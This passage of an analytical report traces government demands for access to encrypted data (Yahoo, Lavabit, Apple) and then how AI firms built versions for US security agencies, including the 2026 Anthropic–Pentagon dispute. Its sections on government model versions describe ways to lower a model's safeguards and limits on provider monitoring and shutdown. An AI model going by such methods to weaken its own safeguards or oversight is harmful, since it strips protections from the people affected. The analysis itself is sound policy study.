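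Hardly anyone bought Clipper devices. Blaze wrote in the caption to a Flickr photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a sound checksum. A programmed chip cost $26 while software was making encryption almost free, and the database of keys would have been an obvious target for spies. Officials tried to revive the idea under the name "key recovery", then gave up and relaxed the export rules.

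### Yahoo's secret defeat

Customers could refuse to buy Clipper devices, but Yahoo's users did not know that the government was demanding some users' communications. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order American companies to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received such orders that November and refused to comply, so the government took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

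Yahoo argued that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, because they could cover Americans travelling or living abroad. It had to make this case without seeing some of the classified procedures that the government gave the judge. The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. When the company still did not comply during its appeal, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

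At that rate the fine would have come to $1.75 million in the first week and about $26 million after four. In the fifteenth week the total would have passed the $44.6 billion that Microsoft had recently offered for all of Yahoo. Yahoo began to comply in May. In August the court of review upheld the orders, holding that surveillance of foreign powers for national security did not need a warrant and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable.

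The court published a redacted version of its ruling in January 2009. Other companies could learn that someone had fought and lost, but Yahoo's name was blacked out. Yahoo could not identify itself until 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. The court papers, including the request for the fine, became public in September 2014.

The defeat may have affected Yahoo's later decisions. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a string of characters supplied by US intelligence. Two former employees told Reuters that executives had obeyed partly because they expected to lose another challenge. Yahoo called the article misleading and said no such scanning existed on its systems.

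### Lavabit's master key

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an email service with about 400,000 users, from Dallas. It encrypted paying customers' stored messages so that only the user's password could unlock them, which meant Levison could not simply open a mailbox. In June 2013 federal agents came to him about one customer, whose name the government blacked out of the court papers. A badly redacted document confirmed in 2016 that the customer was Edward Snowden.

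The first court order covered only the customer's metadata, such as the addresses he wrote to and the times he logged in, and required Lavabit to give technical help. Levison said he could provide the data but did not want to defeat his own system. Two weeks later he offered to write the code himself and deliver the results after 60 days, for $2,000. Prosecutors turned him down because they wanted the data as it arrived.

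The prosecutors then obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private encryption keys. A website uses such keys to prove its identity, but in Lavabit's configuration they also protected every user's connection. Anyone who held them could decrypt all the traffic between Lavabit and its customers, including the passwords that unlocked their stored mail. The prosecutors promised that a filter would pick out the one customer's metadata and that nobody would look at the rest. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, had no way to check this. The judge told Levison's lawyer that the demand was broad because of the way his client had built the system.

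On August 2 Levison handed over the keys as 11 pages of print in 4-point type, which the government called largely illegible. The judge ordered him to provide them in a usable form and fined him $5,000 for each day of delay. He complied after two days, and on August 8 he closed Lavabit, so there was no new traffic for the key to unlock. In a farewell note, he told customers that he had chosen not to "become complicit in crimes against the American people". A gag order prevented him from telling them what had happened until the court unsealed the papers in October. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, largely because he had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court. It therefore never decided whether the government could demand a company's master key.

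### Apple and the locked iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C. Agents had a warrant, and the county, which owned the phone, consented to a search. Apple gave them the phone's iCloud backups, but the last one dated from October. The county had also reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request, which ruled out a new automatic backup.

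The phone itself was locked with a passcode, which Apple does not know. The passcode is part of what unlocks the data, so nobody can read the data without it. The phone's chip takes about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take 13 minutes, and all million six-digit codes about 22 hours. To prevent this, the software imposes increasingly long delays after wrong guesses and can be set to erase the phone's contents after ten.

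On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system that lacked those protections and accepted passcode guesses through a cable. Only Apple could do this, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other decisions. The Act dates from 1789 and does not mention software, just as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, does not mention AI. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the All Writs Act to make a telephone company help with a wiretap, after considering how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the police could manage without its help.

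Apple refused in an open letter to its customers. In court it made several arguments:

- Congress had considered whether to make companies provide this kind of access and had not done so, and a court could not fill the gap.
- The work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, followed by a stream of similar requests from other police forces.
- Computer code is a form of speech, and the government may not compel a company to write what it disagrees with.
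- The finished tool would work on other phones, and criminals or foreign governments would try to get it.

The government answered that it wanted access to one phone, that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards, and that Apple was mainly protecting its brand.

While that case was pending, James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, ruled for Apple in a drug case. On February 29 he held that the All Writs Act does not let courts grant powers that Congress has declined to grant. The Brooklyn phone ran older software, so Apple could have extracted its data without writing new code, as it had in about 70 earlier cases. The ruling therefore went further than Apple needed in California, but it did not bind the court there.

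No higher court resolved the disagreement. On March 21, the day before the California hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it dropped the case. FBI director James Comey implied the bureau had paid more than $1.3 million, while Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. In the Brooklyn case, someone gave the government the passcode. A draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data under a court order never reached a vote.

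In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. He concluded that Comey and others had told Congress and the court the truth as they knew it, since the FBI had no working method at the time. But the unit that handled the phone had not asked everyone in the bureau who might have one. The head of another technical unit learned of the problem only days before the government went to court. He then contacted a vendor who had already finished about 90% of the work on a method. One senior official feared that the chief of the unit handling the phone had wanted a court victory over Apple more than a technical solution, and the chief was unhappy when the vendor's success ended the case. These findings badly weaken the claim that the order was necessary, one of the tests the Supreme Court set in 1977.

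### Apple and the British notice

Britain was the next government to press Apple, and it had a law designed for the purpose. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to build and maintain the means to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

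The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. This is end-to-end encryption, like the extra layer on some TETRA radios, so even Apple cannot read the data. Without the setting, Apple holds keys to ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and phone backups, and can hand them over under a warrant.

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice in January requiring it to be able to read fully encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly reported that the order covered all the data customers stored on iCloud, not just data protected by Advanced Data Protection. The magazine relied on a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", which let the judges consider the law without the government admitting anything.

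Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that month. In its public statement, Apple did not mention an order, but repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key "and we never will". Fifteen other kinds of data stayed end-to-end encrypted, as did Apple's messages and video calls. Apple could not switch the setting off for people who already used it, because it did not have their keys, so it said it would give them time to switch it off themselves. The withdrawal left British users with a weaker version of iCloud than everyone else, but it did not satisfy the reported demand, which also covered users abroad.

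Apple challenged the notice before the tribunal. The home secretary asked the tribunal to hold the hearing without listing it publicly. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. On April 7 they published the parties' names and the subject of the case.

By then the American government had taken Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about a foreign power gaining access to Americans' data, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to back down. The new order reportedly applied only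 to British users, which EFF (2025) considered no improvement. Keenan and Basri infer that the British government either replaced the first notice or substantially changed it under American pressure.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the government's evidence was that it had looked into press reports quoting Home Office sources and identified no government source. The government produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

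On November 19, 2026 the tribunal rejected this position and confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri write that no court had ever publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 that will also cover a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. Britons who had not turned on Advanced Data Protection before Apple withdrew it still cannot do so.

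Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that, under the gag, Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general about the matter but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

### The investigators' case

In most democracies a judge can authorise the police to search a house, open a letter or listen to a telephone call. Encryption that the manufacturer cannot remove puts some evidence out of reach whatever the judge decides. After the November ruling the British government argued that such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". It added that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had (statement quoted in full in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). For the ten kinds of iCloud data,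 that accurately describes how the service worked before Apple introduced the new setting in 2022.

In each case, the investigators also offered limits on how they would use the access. Clipper had two custodians, Lavabit would have had a filter, and Apple could have kept its special software in its own building. The Home Office says it does not seek blanket access and would need authorisation for each account, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*.

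When a company does not help, the alternative is often worse for the public. The method the FBI bought in 2016 to open an iPhone relied on a flaw that Apple did not know about and so could not fix. The method was also expensive. In February 2016 the Manhattan district attorney said his office had 175 Apple devices it could not open, and a local prosecutor cannot spend $1 million on each.

Critics reply that investigators cope well without special access. Blaze noted in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 American wiretaps reported for the previous year, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. Most messages exist in readable form on some device that the police can seize or hack. But the wiretap count leaves out locked phones, and investigators have little reason to apply for a wiretap that they know will produce nothing.

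The objection that criminals would choose other products is also weaker for iCloud than it was for Clipper. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew that police could get access. That is plausible, since most people, including most criminals, leave their photos wherever their phone stores them.

The strongest argument against the investigators' case is that the access covers everybody, even when its use is limited. A court order can restrict what agents read, but it cannot stop an intruder from stealing the key or taking over the mechanism, as an intruder did at Juniper by replacing a constant. A later government can also change the rules. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the PGP encryption program, warned the Senate in 1996 that "the wrong technology infrastructure" would let such a government watch everyone who opposed it. The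 investigators' case is therefore much stronger for a single phone, with a warrant and a consenting owner, than for a standing ability to read a whole service. Even for the phone, it depends on Apple being able to refuse later requests or on judges examining each one.

### What the companies that held out had in common

| Dispute | Did the public know at the time? | Could the company already unlock the data? | What the company did |
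|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | No | Yes | Complied after losing in court |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Not until it closed | Not directly, but it held a key that would expose it | Surrendered the key and closed |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Yes | No, but it could have written software to help | Refused until the government withdrew |
| Apple and Britain, from 2025 | Yes, through leaks | Not with Advanced Data Protection | Withdrew the setting and went to court |

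Of these companies, only Apple fought a government demand without eventually complying or shutting down, so most of the evidence about what makes resistance possible comes from one unusual company. Companies that comply quietly also leave little evidence, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies resist.

Apple could afford a long legal fight and almost any fine, because it had about $216 billion in cash and securities at the start of 2016. Levison gave in after two days of fines at $5,000 a day, and Yahoo, though far larger than Lavabit, could not have endured a fine that doubled every week. Apple also had a commercial reason to fight. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) argues that offering encryption nobody else could remove made business sense for technology companies at the time, and that the race to build AI features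 has since weakened this incentive.

Publicity helped in both of Apple's cases, although the company did not always seek it. The New York Times reported that Apple had asked the FBI to apply for the 2016 order under seal, but that the government made it public. Apple could then appeal to its customers, and Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies and experts filed arguments in its support. In Britain, Apple was barred from discussing the demand, but the leak to the Washington Post led the American government to get involved. Yahoo fought under the same kind of secrecy, and nobody leaked its case.

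What a government had to ask for depended on the product's design. Yahoo could read its customers' mail, so an order to hand it over required no engineering and left the company no technical objection. Lavabit had encrypted its mailboxes, but a single key protected all the connections to them, and the court could order its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand it over in an afternoon. Apple had nothing to hand over in 2016, so the government had to argue that it could force the company's engineers to help. That was a much harder legal claim, and a judge in Brooklyn had just rejected a milder version of it.

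Apple's last advantage was that it could stop offering a feature in one country and keep selling phones there. The first notice under the British law reportedly covered users worldwide, which would have partly removed that advantage. Apple refused to build a backdoor and withdrew the encryption setting in Britain instead. This still gave the Home Office much of what it wanted, because Apple can read the iCloud backups of British customers who had not already turned the setting on. Martin reports that Apple appears to have effectively complied with the notice in this way.

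The retreat from the worldwide demand owed much to pressure from Washington, which Apple could count on only because the demand came from another government. In 2016, when the US government itself demanded access, Apple had no foreign power to speak for it and could not have left the American market. Apple was still waiting for a judge's decision when a vendor sold the FBI another way into the phone.

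## AI models adapted for government customers

In 2016 Apple went to court rather than write a special version of its software for the FBI. AI companies have willingly made special versions of their models for American security agencies, and have announced most of them in press releases. These versions may refuse fewer requests, run on a classified network or come with looser contract terms. The government buys them for its own staff, and there is no public evidence that they give it access to other customers' data.

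### Claude Gov and the exceptions before it

Anthropic first changed its contracts for government customers without changing the model. Its usage policy has allowed exceptions for some of these customers since at least June 2024, when *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force.

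Even when a contract exception allows an analyst's question, the model may refuse to answer it. In June 2025 Anthropic addressed this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence documents better and are stronger in languages that matter to the agencies. Agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments.

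Anthropic later described the change more broadly in its 2026 complaint against the government, writing that Claude Gov was "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Its examples included military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. The law student Doğa Özden quotes the passage in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* and infers that Claude Gov could still refuse some requests, probably including those for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

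### The contracts of 2025 and the Pentagon's own platform

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the companies may receive much less. Anthropic said its two-year agreement would include prototypes fine-tuned on defence data, meaning existing models trained further on the military's own material.

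OpenAI and the Pentagon described their contract differently. OpenAI (2025) gave examples such as improving health care for service members, analysing purchasing data and supporting cyber defence, and said that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon wrote that the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains", in a notice quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI awarded $200 million US defense contract*. The year before, OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but still forbade weapons development, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. OpenAI also offered custom national security models "on a limited basis", but did not explain how they would differ from its standard models.

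In December 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its more than three million staff and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini for Government came first. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude off. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government were added on August 31, 2026, when the platform had about 1.7 million users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that September figure to a Pentagon official.

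Claude was already in use on classified networks in 2025, through Anthropic's partner Palantir. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work in February 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not specify any models, prices or tests.

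| Product | Supplier | In use from | Information it may handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic | By June 2025 | Classified, including top secret |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Google | December 2025 | Sensitive but unclassified |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | August 2026 | Sensitive but unclassified |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Starshield AI | August 2026 | Sensitive but unclassified |

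The Pentagon says it wants many suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one. An official gave Nextgov/FCW a more everyday reason, preferring Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, because a company that insists on a restriction can lose the work to a competitor that doesn't.

### Cyber-capable models at the NSA

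The least documented government use involves Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company offers only to approved organisations. In June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign systems and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk about three months earlier.

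Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). In August, Antipov (2026) wrote on a Russian security news site that the NSA was still secretly testing Mythos on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A Russian trade site is a poor source on secret American operations, so this claim deserves much less weight than the two June reports.

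If the June report is right, the NSA's terms must permit uses that Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids. That policy bars customers from breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, and Anthropic kept the ban on malicious cyber operations when it announced its exceptions in 2024. Either the exceptions have grown since then, or Anthropic doesn't regard legally authorised government hacking as malicious. Outsiders can't tell which, because the contract isn't public.

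OpenAI has handled the NSA differently, at least on paper. In March 2026 it announced that the Pentagon had agreed not to let the NSA or its other intelligence agencies use OpenAI's services under the February agreement. Serving those agencies would require a new agreement.

### How a government version can differ

A provider can adapt a model in several ways, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

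Training changes a model's weights, which changes its tendency to help or refuse. A developer could make a model less likely to refuse classified work by training it on examples in which it summarises a document marked "secret" instead of declining. Undoing this change takes more training.

The system prompt is quicker to change. A provider could use it to tell the model that the user is a cleared intelligence analyst and that classification markings are normal, then delete those sentences the next day.

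Safety filters, also called classifiers, are programs separate from the model that check requests and answers and block some of them. A provider can loosen a filter without changing the model. Customers other than governments can get this too. Anthropic has application programmes through which approved security researchers and life scientists may receive adjusted safeguards.

Contract terms govern the customer but do not change the model's behaviour, so the model may refuse a task the contract permits or perform one it does not permit.

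A provider can host the model on its own computers, in a cloud reserved for the government or on a classified network, and that choice determines who can reach the running model.

Companies combine these methods differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", along with technical controls that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI accuses other, unnamed labs of reducing their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. Anthropic partly fits that description, since Claude Gov refuses less and Anthropic's contracts ruled out certain uses.

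A contractual ban works only if the customer obeys it or the provider can discover a violation. A filter works without the customer's cooperation, but it checks requests one at a time, and some abuses are visible only across many requests. For example, summarising one person's phone records could be ordinary intelligence work, but doing it for a million people would be mass surveillance.

### Who can watch the model, and who can switch it off

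OpenAI says it can check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. Under the February agreement, it supplies the model only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters, and involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. It lists three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

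The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the company's red lines. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In other cases, OpenAI relies on how the models are hosted, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost contact with its operators, but less convincing for a weapon with a dependable data link. OpenAI also says that later changes to the law could not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. However, the published passages give a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

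Anthropic appears to have had little more control over Claude on classified networks than a maker of cipher machines has after a sale. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, stated in the company's lawsuit against the government that Anthropic could not see what military users typed, change the model during an operation or shut it off remotely.

Data on GenAI.mil stay inside the government's environment, and OpenAI doesn't use them to train its public models, according to the company's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). This protects military information but may make misuse harder for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI did not say in that announcement whether its staff could review conversations.

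The Pentagon wants still more independence from its suppliers. In its August 2025 guide to buying AI, the department told contracting officers to seek the intellectual property rights they need to modify and upgrade military systems. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that, depending on the negotiations, the department could make these changes with or without the original contractor. These rights matter because the military keeps weapons for decades. In 2006, government auditors found that missing data rights had limited its choices for maintaining aircraft such as the F-22. Several of the eight companies in the May agreements, including Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, have also released models with open weights, which a customer can retrain without the supplier.

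A supplier's right to stop work may also be limited. Trope notes that standard federal procurement contracts require contractors to keep working during a dispute. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a contract type largely exempt from those procurement rules, so its right to stop depended on terms the public hasn't seen.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but its announcement gave no scores. A model that refuses less should score differently on any test that counts refusals. OpenAI said it doesn't supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

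Researchers outside government can't test these claims, because only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov. Methods for detecting a changed model from outside, such as the nearly tied prompts of Chauvin and colleagues, require sending it questions. GenAI.mil's products have cleared the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, which shows that the system holding them is secure enough for sensitive unclassified data, but this accreditation doesn't measure what a model refuses or how often it is wrong.

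The government can run its own tests and has more leverage over the suppliers than most customers do, as the Swiss authorities had with Crypto AG. But these checks protect the buyer and do little for people who might become the subject of an intelligence report or the target of a strike that the model helped prepare.

### Federal rules on what a model may favour

Some government requirements concern a model's politics. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and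 failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays for removing the system.

In December 2025, the White House budget office turned the order into purchasing instructions with memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents such as the usage policy and a model card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including information about system prompts and tests for bias.

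The government has a fair interest in not buying a model with a hidden political slant, and a supplier can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's instructions. This gives federal buyers information that private customers often lack. But the order is hardly neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not promote. It also directed the budget office to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems, which outsiders know least about.

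These rules could also affect people outside the government, because a supplier may find it simpler to adjust one model for everyone than to make a separate federal version. Export rules weakened the GEA-1 phone cipher for subscribers at home in this way, since they used the same version as everyone else.

### The comparison with export-grade ciphers

Foreign buyers of export-grade encryption got a weaker version, often without knowing it, and the hidden weakness in TEA1 radios put their buyers at risk. AI providers instead sell their home government a version with fewer restrictions, and both sides advertise the sale. Agencies that buy Claude Gov know that it refuses less and want it for that reason.

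Claude Gov's existence is public, and the secrecy now covers how its training differs, which requests it still refuses and what its users have asked it to do. The risk has also moved from the customer to people who never bought the product. The terms added to OpenAI's contract in March 2026 forbid deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The terms give foreigners no equivalent protection, so they have to rely on whatever other limits apply to foreign intelligence work.

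A special version for the American government is not evidence that the version an ordinary foreign customer gets is weaker. A Brazilian ministry that uses the public Claude is no less protected because the NSA has a different model. But the ministry does learn that its supplier works closely with an agency that may want to read its messages, and it can't tell from the public version whether that relationship goes beyond supplying a special model.

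### For and against special versions

The best argument for special versions is that ordinary safeguards fit intelligence work badly. Developers restrict how public models respond to stolen documents, weapons and plans for violence, which an intelligence analyst may have to read about every day. When an analyst needs a summary of a captured attack plan, refusing to provide one protects nobody. A separate version lets the company solve this without loosening the safeguards on the model everyone else uses.

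There is also a democratic argument for letting the government decide how to use what it buys. *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, who observed that nobody would want the maker of the F-35 to tell the Pentagon which missions the aircraft could fly. He thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, and complained that a defence secretary and a company's chief executive currently settle them by haggling.

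One argument against adapting models for governments is that few people outside the negotiations can see what a company has conceded, and each concession becomes the starting point for the next request. In 2024 Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. By 2025 it was selling a model that refused less, and law enforcement agencies were frustrated that they still couldn't use Claude for certain surveillance tasks, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. In June 2025 OpenAI required the Pentagon to follow OpenAI's policies when using its models, and eight months later it agreed to allow "all lawful purposes". OpenAI argues that its technical controls make the later deal safer than earlier ones in the industry, so the looser wording doesn't prove that the protections got weaker. But the public can read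 only some of the wording and can't test the controls.

A limit built into a model is harder to bargain away than one in a contract, because removing it may require the company to retrain the model. Özden argues that forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment, since the company expresses its values through training. Apple made a related argument about computer code in 2016. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain a version of Claude with no restrictions.

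## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months over two limits in the company's usage policy when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept the limits, and the government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. It also designated the company a supply chain risk, a procurement finding that excludes a supplier's product from government systems on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far reached opposite conclusions.

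The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but most of those facts come from emails, memos and sworn statements that anyone can check in the court file.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

In January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already much looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The NSA's reported use of Mythos for hacking may therefore have been within Anthropic's terms.

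From the start, Anthropic had barred military users from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both bans were written terms with no technical enforcement. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

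In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this general policy in a memo instructing officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Under such a clause, the law still limits what the customer may do, but the supplier's own policy adds no further limits.

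Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from early December until March 4. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance limit on the grounds that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can lawfully hold far more records than their staff could ever read, and a model removes that practical limit. Better models would weaken the first argument but not the second, which would hold until Congress changed the law.

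Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the national defence, to compel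 Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear the company. This is good evidence, because an official who feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models would have had little to gain from forcing it to supply them. It is not conclusive, since a customer can badly need a product and still distrust its maker.

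Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that he could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this barred military suppliers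 from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and the Treasury and others followed the next week.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk analysis dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on two laws:

- Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that foreign suppliers could leave military systems open to attack.
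- Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI and the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but its three published red lines largely overlap with Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold whatever the law allowed, whereas OpenAI's contract terms on autonomous weapons only follow existing law and Pentagon policy, and the company relies on running the model's safety filters itself. OpenAI therefore has a weaker promise from the Pentagon than Anthropic had, but some ability to check whether the Pentagon keeps it, which Anthropic lacked.

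In an internal memo that the news site The Information obtained, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had told the public was "just straight up lies". He believed the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump.

In March, after the designation, the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans to OpenAI's contract. That makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon found a written limit on domestic surveillance unacceptable in itself. The wording may have mattered, since a ban on "deliberate" surveillance leaves the Pentagon more room than a ban on mass surveillance. The public cannot compare the two contracts in full.

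In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with OpenAI and seven other companies, but did not say whether any of them had kept their own limits on use.

### Why there were two lawsuits

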